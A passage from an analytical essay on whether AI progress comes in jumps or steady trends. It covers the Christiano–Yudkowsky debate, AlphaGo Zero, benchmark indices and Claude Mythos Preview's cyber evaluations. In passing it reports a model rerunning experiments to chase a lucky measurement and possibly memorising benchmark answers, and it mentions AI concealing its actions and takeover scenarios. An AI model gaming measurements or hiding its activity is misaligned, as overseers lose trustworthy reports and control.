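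Within days Hanson noticed a problem. Citations may depend on a paper's rank in its field, so that the best paper of the year gets about the same share whether it is slightly better than the second or a hundred times better. The curve would then look the same in every field, however lumpy its progress. He thought this unlikely, but suggested that the value of patents might be more direct evidence. Commenters added that academics in all fields may cite in similar ways, and that companies keep some of their most valuable work secret. Hanson answered that people who call machine learning lumpy point to published results, so published results are a fair place to look.

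*Lumpiness*, a wiki page on Hanson's use of the word, argues that if many small insights work only once the last one is found, capabilities would still jump even though citations would be spread over many papers. It also suggests that one team might leap ahead even if AI is no lumpier than other fields.

Another weakness is that the similarity between fields, which makes the test attractive, also suggests that it cannot detect much. If fields as different as physics and economics really have similar curves, then either all fields are about equally lumpy or citations are a poor measure of lumpiness. A normal result for machine learning would fit both explanations, so only a large deviation would be informative.

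Nobody appears to have run this test. The closest work is Harrison (2024), *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, which covers AI papers from 1983 to 2023 and finds that average numbers of citations and co-authors have risen. Averages do not show how unequal the distribution is, and part of the sample includes only papers with more than 15 citations, which excludes most of the small advances the test must count.

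### Six months to a rival

Yudkowsky had written that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason would be Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise. Other groups soon built it without either. In April 2018, six months after DeepMind's paper, Facebook's program OpenGo won all 20 games it played against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The humans had unlimited time, while the program took up to 50 seconds a move. Tian and colleagues trained a later, better-documented version on 2,000 GPUs, and it reached superhuman strength in nine days.

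Volunteers took longer than DeepMind to train a top Go program. Shortly after the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared, the programmer who later started Leela Zero estimated in *Zero performance*, a mailing-list message, that repeating the 40-day run would take him about 1,700 years. He proposed sharing the work and expected perhaps ten people to join, or 80 if he was very lucky. In April 2018 Facebook's program beat Leela Zero by 980 games to 18. Leela Zero took more than a year to reach the top level and trained on some of Facebook's data, according to Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a post by the developer of KataGo, another Go program.

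The Chinese technology company Tencent built PhoenixGo on the AlphaGo Zero design, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the company released a trained network. PhoenixGo won a world AI Go competition in 2018. Tian and colleagues also list proprietary programs of the same kind, including the Chinese programs FineArt and Golaxy.

According to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019), DeepMind explained AlphaGo Zero's algorithms but did not release its code or trained networks, whose release would have cut the cost of replication by several orders of magnitude. Other groups had to guess some settings, such as the constant *c* in the search. DeepMind had also published the first AlphaGo's method, but Tanksley and Wunsch report that attempts to copy it failed, largely because it needed hundreds of thousands of expert games that were hard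 to obtain. AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules of the game. Publication and a simpler method together made the short lag possible.

This evidence supports both men on different points. Yudkowsky was right that a simple design could replace a great deal of specialised knowledge. But because the design was simple, rivals could copy it from a paper, and DeepMind did not stay far ahead for long. The computation needed also fell quickly. By early 2019 KataGo, which began as one person's spare-time project, had overtaken Facebook's program after 19 days of training on about 27 GPUs. Its paper, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), estimates that it learned about 50 times as efficiently.

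The lag before Facebook's 20–0 result is longer, at fifteen months, if one counts from January 2017, when Master won its 60 games. Outsiders could see then that DeepMind had something new, but they did not learn how it worked until October.

### Lumpy, broad and secret

In a 2023 essay quoted in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Panickssery, 2023), Hanson gave a more general reason to doubt a local explosion. He argued that very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time are each quite rare, so advances that are all three must be rarer still. He put the probability of the whole scenario, which also requires an AI whose goals change radically without its owners noticing, at much less than 1%.

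AlphaGo Zero meets the first condition at most, and even there Master accounts for much of the gain. The gain was also narrow. AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, but all three games have fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, which is true of few jobs. The size of the gain also varied between games. In chess, where specialists had been improving programs for decades, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against the leading program Stockfish and lost 6. Counting draws as half a win, that is a lead of only about 50 Elo points. DeepMind also kept the method to itself for less than a year.

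Other cases meet different conditions. The atomic bomb was lumpy and largely secret but not broad, while farming and industry were broad but neither lumpy nor secret. Grace's count of large jumps gives a rough idea of how rare lumpy technologies are, but nobody seems to have made a similar count of broad or secret ones.

The combination is less rare if the conditions tend to occur together. If each held for one technology in ten, independently, all three would hold for one in a thousand. But Vasco Grilo, a reader of Panickssery's post, objected that the first two are probably correlated, since an AI able to improve itself would probably progress quickly. If half of all very lumpy advances were also broad, all three conditions would hold for one technology in 200. Secrecy might also be correlated with them, because a company with a large lead has more to lose by publishing, though it could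 earn more by selling what it has.

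## Frontier AI models since 2023: a faster trend or a series of jumps

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that a neglected field can produce a sudden jump in capability, but disagreed about whether a field with many competitors and heavy investment can. Large language models, which are AI systems trained mainly on text, are a closer test of this disagreement than AlphaGo Zero. One team built AlphaGo Zero to play one game, while several rich companies have competed to build large language models since 2023.

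### Why Christiano expected small steps

Christiano's claim that somebody builds a slightly worse version first depends on two beliefs he explained in the 2021 discussions. He thinks that valuable technology nearly always takes a lot of work, and that more people work on a technology when the reward is larger. The Wright brothers could surprise the world because few people were trying to fly and the first aeroplane was worth almost nothing to its owners. Once thousands of people have searched a field, they are unlikely to have missed a single idea that would make the best product ten times better.

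Christiano expected investors to close the remaining gaps. He argued that if a company can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could profitably have raised half as much to train one that would merely transform it. He thought AlphaGo broke the trend in Go because a large laboratory had entered a field of individual programmers, and that even this jump put Go programs only a few years ahead. Once large laboratories are competing, a jump from that cause cannot happen again. He estimated that spending on AI research was roughly $10 billion a year in 2021 and expected it to reach trillions before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

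Yudkowsky doubted that money has this effect. He replied that a discovery may need 20 people or 200, but that core research teams often stop improving beyond about 50, and that there is not always an earlier system that does much of the same job. A slightly worse AI might exist, but its results might not be the ones that persuade a board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. It also might not appear in economic figures, because he expected regulators to hold so much back. In his example, the company that ends the world could also have built a true self-driving car, which regulators would not have approved until a few years later.

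He suggested that a powerful AI might be like a neural network that hardly works until its builders learn one training trick. Christiano answered that this happens all the time to individual projects but not to the best system in a field, because its builders have already tried the known tricks.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took part in the discussions, used the Wright brothers' first flight to explain the difference between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views. Yudkowsky's equivalent of that flight is the arrival of AGI, while Christiano's is something like AlexNet in 2012, so in his view AI is already in the long period of improvement that followed. Carl Shulman, another participant, expected AI to speed up its own development, but he gave a low probability to a huge algorithmic leap at the same moment because it would be an extra coincidence.

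These views predict much the same thing for the years before AGI, which makes them hard to test. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's code-writing system of 2021, stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. He also expected most benchmark trends to hold at the next measurement, partly because developers aim at benchmarks. Smooth progress on benchmarks is therefore only weak evidence against his view. Christiano complained that a view compatible with any outcome should not get credit afterwards for the one that occurs.

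### A wager on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement that events could settle. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school pupils, with six problems worth seven points each, spread over two days of four and a half hours. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from early 2022, Christiano recorded an 8% probability that an AI built before the contest could win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had also given about 8%, with a median date of 2039.

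Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem. He usually counted problem 6 as the hardest, but used problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 algebra, because some kinds of problem that are hard for people are easy for machines.

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one short of gold. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six problems for 35 points, the minimum for gold, with three former medallists marking the answers. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model, marked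 by the contest's officials. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose within the time limit. According to readers' comments under Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with his confirmation.

Neither company's model solved problem 6 in 2025, so Christiano's more confident forecast held. It had nearly failed a year earlier, when AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants had managed. But because that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, his rule counted problem 3 as the hardest, and AlphaProof did not solve it. AlphaProof also took far more than the permitted time.

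Christiano proposed scoring the result in bits, where one bit doubles the odds that one forecaster is better than the other. Yudkowsky earns log₂(16/8) = 1 bit for the gold medal. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit. By this measure, someone who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano first endorsed that conclusion and then softened it, because neither of them had thought carefully about Olympiad problems.

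He also wrote in advance that if he lost, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. A gold medal would suggest to him that engineering effort and laboratories' choices limit progress more than the steady scaling of models does. But he warned that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was hardly a trend to extrapolate.

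One commenter, a jury member for a similar contest, argued that a gold medal might be weak evidence of general ability. In a favourable year such as 2015, a program with special solvers for geometry and certain equations might score 35 points without coming close to solving the hardest problem. The systems that won gold in 2025 were general language models, so this objection mostly doesn't apply to them.

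The gold medal is poor evidence of a jump, however. A slightly worse system had missed gold by one point the year before, and two companies reached it within days of each other. Christiano was wrong about the date, so he underestimated the rate of progress, but the way AI reached gold fits his picture of gradual takeoff rather well.

### Epoch's index and the acceleration of 2024

One contest says little about how fast AI as a whole is improving. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. Each AI model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The expected score is

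score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that together best reproduce all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the steepness is 0.2, a model ten points below the benchmark's difficulty scores 12% and one ten points above it scores 88%. No model has to take every test, because models that took both an old test and a new one place both tests on the same scale.

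Only differences on this scale are meaningful, and a point does not correspond to a fixed amount of economic value. Because the index averages over many benchmarks, a leap in one narrow skill hardly changes it, just as one invention rarely changes the growth rate of a whole economy. The index also would not reflect the kind of hidden precursor that Yudkowsky describes until someone tested for it, because it covers only abilities that benchmarks measure.

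In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. This was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Epoch AI's later estimate, with data to 1 September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The higher rate has therefore lasted for more than two years without clearly rising again.

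That is a growth-rate jump. At 15 points a year, the frontier gained about 36 points between April 2024 and September 2026, which would have taken about four and a half years at the old rate. The best models are therefore roughly two years ahead of the earlier trend, though each may have been only slightly ahead of the one before it. Even if a single model had made the whole gain, it would not count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' ten-year standard.

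The date of the change is less certain than its size. A fit with two straight lines must place a bend at some date, and a gradual acceleration through 2024 would produce much the same fit. The bend falls a few months before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. If that training method caused the acceleration, Yudkowsky can fairly cite it as an insight that economic trends did not predict.

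### How long a task AI can finish

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures progress in a unit that is easier to picture, the time a task takes a skilled person. It establishes this time for a collection of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

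| Model | Date | Epoch index | METR 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, found that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 (about 1.9 doublings a year), every 131 days since 2023 (about 2.8) and every 89 days since 2024 (about 4.1). The rate is faster over shorter windows, as expected if progress has sped up, but shorter windows also contain fewer models, so chance affects their estimates more.

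Other estimates are a little slower. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives roughly four months. Doubling every four months gives six doublings in two years, while METR's estimate gives more than eight, which would make the horizon nearly five times as long.

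The two measures agree fairly well where they overlap. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and the horizon doubled about six times, so each doubling corresponds to about four points. At that ratio, a rise of 14 or 15 points a year equals a doubling about every three and a half months, which falls between METR's figure and the others.

The horizons can also be used to estimate roughly the size of a single step. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January table, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours ten weeks later. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) reports a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%, so the step was between 1.2 and 1.5 doublings. A trend of doubling every 89 days predicts 0.8. By the method that AI Impacts used for ships and explosives, Opus 4.6 was one or two months ahead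 of trend, but METR's estimates for tasks of this length are uncertain by more than that.

METR no longer has enough long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires tasks that it often fails, but the newest models complete most of the suite. Their estimates therefore depend on a handful of the longest tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its figure for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound, and it has said that its June figures for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, are not robust. By early October 2026 it had published no horizon for GPT-6 Astra. The horizons show an acceleration up to the start of 2026, but they do not show whether it has since continued,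 stopped or given way to a more abrupt change.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months

A benchmark released in 2026 seems to show a much more sudden change. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026), which runs the test, gave the best AI score as 0.50% in the revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Over the same months, Epoch's index rose at about its usual rate, which would be six or seven points.

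Steady progress can look like a sudden jump, as a thought experiment from Astral Codex Ten illustrates. An AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but people can observe it only vaguely. Somebody publishes a minor paper the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely the year it goes from 66 to 200, although the IQ tripled in both years.

Tests that need many abilities at once behave like this even when each ability improves steadily. To win an unfamiliar game, a player has to notice what changes on the screen, guess the rules, remember earlier attempts, form a plan and carry it out, and failing at any of these can lose the game. Suppose a task has ten such steps, each with the same independent chance of failure, and developers halve that chance every few months.

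| Chance of failing each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 2.5% | 78% |

Three equal improvements take the score from almost nothing to 60%. Judged by the score alone, this would look like a year or two of failure and then a breakthrough, even though nothing unusual happened to the error rate on each step. The real steps are not equally hard or independent, but any test that requires every step to go right will show the same pattern to some degree.

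Epoch's formula implies that if capability rises in a straight line, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score, should too. For the actual ARC-AGI-3 scores, it was −5.3 in March, −0.8 in late July and 0.5 in early September, a rise of about 1.1 a month and then 1.0 a month. Three points cannot establish a straight line, and the formula is only an approximation here because the test's score also depends on how efficiently a system plays. Still, the scores show no sign of a jump between March and September beyond what steady progress on a steep benchmark would produce.

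On this reading, the ARC-AGI-3 curve is very steep. The logarithm of the odds rose by 5.8 while the index rose by about 6.5 points, so a gain of five index points, or four months of progress, takes a model from 10% to 90%. Nobody could have worked this out in March, because scores near zero depend on a few lucky successes and give very little information about how far away the steep part of the curve is. Even with a perfectly smooth index, a forecaster would have known that a rise was coming but had almost no idea when.

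The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Astra's 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness, a program that passes the game to every company's model in the same way, so that scores are comparable. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on another of the foundation's harnesses, which uses features OpenAI designed to help its models manage what they remember. The model did not improve between the two results, so they suggest that the lack of a memory aid was holding it back. A memory aid like this is the kind of late, decisive part that Yudkowsky expects. But OpenAI's competitors can build such aids too, and this one would have helped a model from March much less.

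The threshold effect explains why people experience sudden changes even when the rate of progress stays the same, which fits Christiano's view. It also means that steady progress on an index can still have sudden consequences. If a dangerous action requires twenty things to go right, AI could move from hopeless to reliable at it within a few months of ordinary progress. This is close to what Yudkowsky has argued about systems that can hide 95% of what they do. The effect should be weaker in most paid work, where a person can take over the steps that the AI fails, than on ARC-AGI-3, which allows no human help.

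### Seven weeks in the lead

Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. The index rises 14 or 15 points a year, or about two points in seven weeks, so new leaders must typically have been only a little better than the models they replaced. This is strong evidence for Christiano's picture of the market for AI models. If one company had found an insight that the others could not match, at least one leader should have held the lead for a very long time.

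Open models, which anybody can download and run, trailed the best model by about four months. At the current rate of progress, that lag amounts to a capability gap of about five points. Before progress accelerated in 2024, it would have amounted to less than three.

How much a five-point gap matters depends on the task. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.2, the leader might score 62% and the open model 38%. On one as steep as ARC-AGI-3 seems to be, the leader could score 90% and the open model 10%, with the open model reaching 90% four months later. A company with a short lead can therefore briefly have a near-monopoly on a particular ability while being only slightly ahead on average.

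New methods spread at about the same speed. OpenAI did not publish how it had trained o1-preview, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model of the same kind, four months later, in January 2025. If training models to reason was the kind of key insight Yudkowsky had in mind, others reproduced it too soon for its discoverers to take control of the field.

Competition has not closed every gap, however. In 2021 Christiano said that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, was selling them at ten times their cost and would not be able to keep that up. He expected Nvidia to do worse than other companies exposed to AI because its rivals now had a large reward for competing with it, and he regarded this as a prediction of his general view. *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, August 2026) reported that revenue was still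 doubling from one year to the next. Revenue doesn't measure markup, and in a growing market a company's revenue can rise while its advantage shrinks. But rivals have clearly not displaced Nvidia the way AI companies displace one another at the top of the index every couple of months. Perhaps chips are harder to copy because a competitor needs factories and years of supporting software as well as a good design.

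The record of lead changes also covers only models that outsiders have been able to score. A laboratory can finish a model, use it internally and release it months later or not at all. Anthropic, for instance, held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release. A model usually stayed best among those with known scores for seven weeks, but a company's private lead could have been longer or shorter. The four-month lag of open models probably looks shorter than it is in ordinary use, because their developers can train them towards well-known benchmarks.

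## Claude Mythos Preview: a gain made in private and matched by rivals

Anthropic has published the date its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, and several outside groups later tested the model. This makes it possible to estimate how long Anthropic's private lead lasted and how large it was.

### Six weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, says that early signs during training suggested the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic delayed internal use for 24 hours to check whether a new model might damage the company's own systems. Staff received the first early version on 24 February 2026.

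The public learned of the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use it to find and fix security flaws. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available.

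Anthropic held the model back because of its skill at finding and exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's developers do not know about. Within a few weeks the model had found thousands, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD could have used it to crash the machine. Anthropic expected other developers, some of them less careful, to have similar models before long, and it wanted defenders to fix important software first. Its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

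On 30 April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that anyone could already use it. In June Anthropic (2026) released a newer model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In October the company opened its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualify for one of three access levels.

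### How far ahead of trend it was

AISI's hardest published result comes from a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete control, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on well-defended systems.

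Other measures give very different answers to whether the model was a jump.

| Measure | Result for Mythos Preview | Against the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's 32-step attack | 3 of 10 attempts | No earlier model had finished |
| AISI's shorter cyber tasks | Solved all six of the longest | Far above, by an uncertain amount |
| METR's 50% time horizon | At least 16 hours | Unclear |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | – | About 7 months ahead |
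| Anthropic's own general index | – | 5 to 7 months ahead |
| Epoch's general index (outside estimate) | 160 to 161.5 | 1 to 2 months ahead |

For the shorter tasks, AISI estimates a time horizon, as METR does. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time for this horizon of 8 months as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each exceeded both trends. But the longest task takes 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more, so a model that solves all six could have a horizon of 12 hours or 100 hours. AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

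METR's result is even less decisive. If horizons double every three to four months, the trend rises from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 17 to 19 hours by early April, so "at least 16 hours" fits both a model on trend and one far above it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the figure belongs to an early version of the model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates the true horizon at 87 hours, nearly three doublings in two months, but nobody can check that estimate with METR's current tasks.

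METR's graph alarmed many people on social media. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, told them to take a deep breath. He also argued that Mythos was not off trend on Epoch's index, a broader measure, and credited the writer Ramez Naam with the point.

Marcus was roughly right about that index. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis from May, used Epoch's public code and Anthropic's published scores. It put the model at 160 to 161.5, one or two months ahead of trend, with an uncertainty of several months. This is consistent with later results, as a straight line between the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra passes through about 160.5 in early April.

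### Why the measures disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging. Suppose a general index gives a tenth of its weight to security tests. A model that is seven months ahead on those tests and on trend everywhere else will be about three weeks ahead overall, a lead too small to distinguish from noise. Both figures would be correct, but the seven-month lead is more relevant to someone worried about cyberattacks.

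Another reason Anthropic's own index differs from Epoch's is that it tracks only Anthropic's models. On that index, the company's progress in the period up to Mythos was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one places the bend in the trend. But a company can speed up by catching up with others. Mythos scored 97.6% on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, far above Anthropic's earlier models but only slightly above the 95% that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored in March.

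Some apparent jumps come from faulty tests. Mythos scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, which put it ten months ahead of the trend. OpenAI had found that at least 82 of those problems were defective, mostly because their tests reject correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and failed the rest would score about 84%, so Mythos must have passed more than half of the defective ones. *How good is Mythos?* suggests that the model had memorised some answers, while Anthropic says that memorisation is not the main cause of its gains.

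The 32-step attack exaggerates differences between models in the same way as ARC-AGI-3, described in the previous section. Opus 4.6 never finished, but it completed an average of 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos, and 28 in its best attempt. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that failed 3.7% of the time at each step would finish three attempts in ten, and a model that failed 1.6% of the time would finish six in ten.

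Even on cyber skills alone, the estimates differ by a factor of nine. *How good is Mythos?* combined several security tests and found the model about three weeks ahead of trend, slightly less than GPT-5.5. A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and found it seven months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), against about three months for GPT-5.5. Epoch attributes most of the difference to two problems with the earlier comparisons. Some used a weaker internal version of Mythos than the one partners received on 7 April, and several older tests were so easy for both models that their scores could hardly differ. The newer tests were hard enough to show a difference, so Epoch's estimate is the better one for the version that partners received.

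It mainly measures exploitation, the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch is much less sure that Mythos was a jump at finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic and its partners had suddenly begun spending heavily on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that its developers had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. As with the Paris Gun, new demand may explain the spike in discoveries as much as new ability does.

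### Nine weeks, four months and longer

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 runs, and that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10. These differences are too small to rank the models, because a model that finishes 3 of 10 runs could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%.

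GPT-5.5 was public within 65 days of 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got their first version of Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI was therefore at most about nine weeks behind that version, and probably less, because it must also have had its own model for some time before releasing it.

That lag is measured against the early Mythos. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had finished before. By August, four publicly released closed models had finished the 32-step attack, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its American counterpart, CAISI. The most capable of them did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. On this one test, rivals took up to four months to match the version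 that partners received in April. Epoch's cyber index, which measures the gap in months of progress instead of calendar months, similarly puts that version about four months ahead of GPT-5.5.

Open models have been slower to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, compares each open model with the earlier closed model it most resembles. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like Opus 4.6 on the shorter tasks, a lag of four months, and like Opus 4.5 on the simulated attacks, a lag of nearly seven months. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns that these comparisons extend only to closed models released in February, so they do not predict how soon an open model will match Mythos or GPT-5.5.

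Kimi K3 gives a first hint of how far open models lag. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it on 16 July, a hundred days after Anthropic announced Mythos. It finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, which would put open models just over three months behind. But one completed attack is weak evidence that a model has caught up. Kimi K3 averaged only 17 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6 in February, which puts the lag at more than five months. It also never reached the most serious kind of exploit in a set of 41 real flaws, while the leading American models reached it in about 20.

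For someone who wants to misuse these skills, how far open models lag matters more than how far OpenAI does. The two institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for their tests, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Once people can download a model, they can also remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot take it back.

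### How a steady private trend can look like a jump

Suppose a laboratory's models improve by one doubling every four months and it normally releases a new one every two months. Customers see steps of half a doubling. If it withholds two models and releases the third, they see one and a half doublings at once, although the laboratory's rate of progress has not changed. AI Impacts' method would not count this as a discontinuity, because six months have passed since the last release. But shortly before the third model's release, anyone judging AI by the best public model would have underestimated the best private one by nearly a factor of three.

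Early disclosure distorts the graph in the other direction. Researchers usually plot a model at the date of its general release, but they plotted Mythos at the date of its announcement. *How good is Mythos?* points out that this alone might account for a lead of a month or two. Similarly, excellent test results for OpenAI's o3 appeared months before the public could use it.

Neither effect explains a seven-month lead on Epoch's cyber index. Anthropic says it interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify, and that those gains came from human research without significant help from AI. It gave external reviewers some more detail but has not said publicly what the research was. If Anthropic is right, this is the kind of private insight that Yudkowsky expects to matter. Rivals soon matched the gains, though, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI found the same insight,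 found another, or reached similar results by spending more.

### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders can sometimes verify what an unreleased model has done without using it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one such model. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians can confirm those results without trusting OpenAI. The manuscripts are much weaker evidence about how often the model fails, what each success cost, or when the model first became able to produce such work.

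Anthropic could not yet safely describe some of the flaws, so for many of these it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document containing the details. The code doesn't reveal the document, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the document existed by April. A laboratory could date its private test results in the same way, though it would still choose which results to record.

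Outside testers know more than they publish. METR and Epoch AI both tested Mythos before its release, but METR publishes a time horizon only once the model is public and METR trusts the estimate. Its figure for Mythos appeared on 8 May, a month after the announcement. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Testers may also have an older version than the one the company is using, as AISI's two sets of results show.

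Much of what the public knows about Mythos comes from its system card, the first Anthropic published for a model it was not putting on general sale. The card is fairly candid. It describes how the model once ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, in search of a lucky measurement. It also reports that 1 of 18 staff surveyed thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher. But the card appeared six weeks after internal use began. It quotes a rule from Anthropic's safety policy that requires the company to update its published risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. As worded, the rule would not require an update for a model used only by Anthropic's staff.

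## Models of AI that speeds up AI research

According to Anthropic, human researchers produced the gains behind Claude Mythos Preview without significant help from AI. Once AI does much of that research, each advance could speed up the next. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of this kind that occurs while computing hardware stays fixed.

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* why it might not. New ideas tend to get harder to find, so an explosion would require AI's research ability to grow faster than the amount of research needed for each further improvement.

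### Ten doublings of software

Let *E* be all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far, and *A* the level of the software. Software twice as good lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers. A simple model makes two assumptions:

- *A* = *E*ʳ, so each doubling of cumulative effort doubles the software *r* times.
- AI does all the research, so the effort it adds each month is proportional to *A*.

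Cumulative effort means work added up over time, so 200 people working for one year contribute as much as 100 people working for two.

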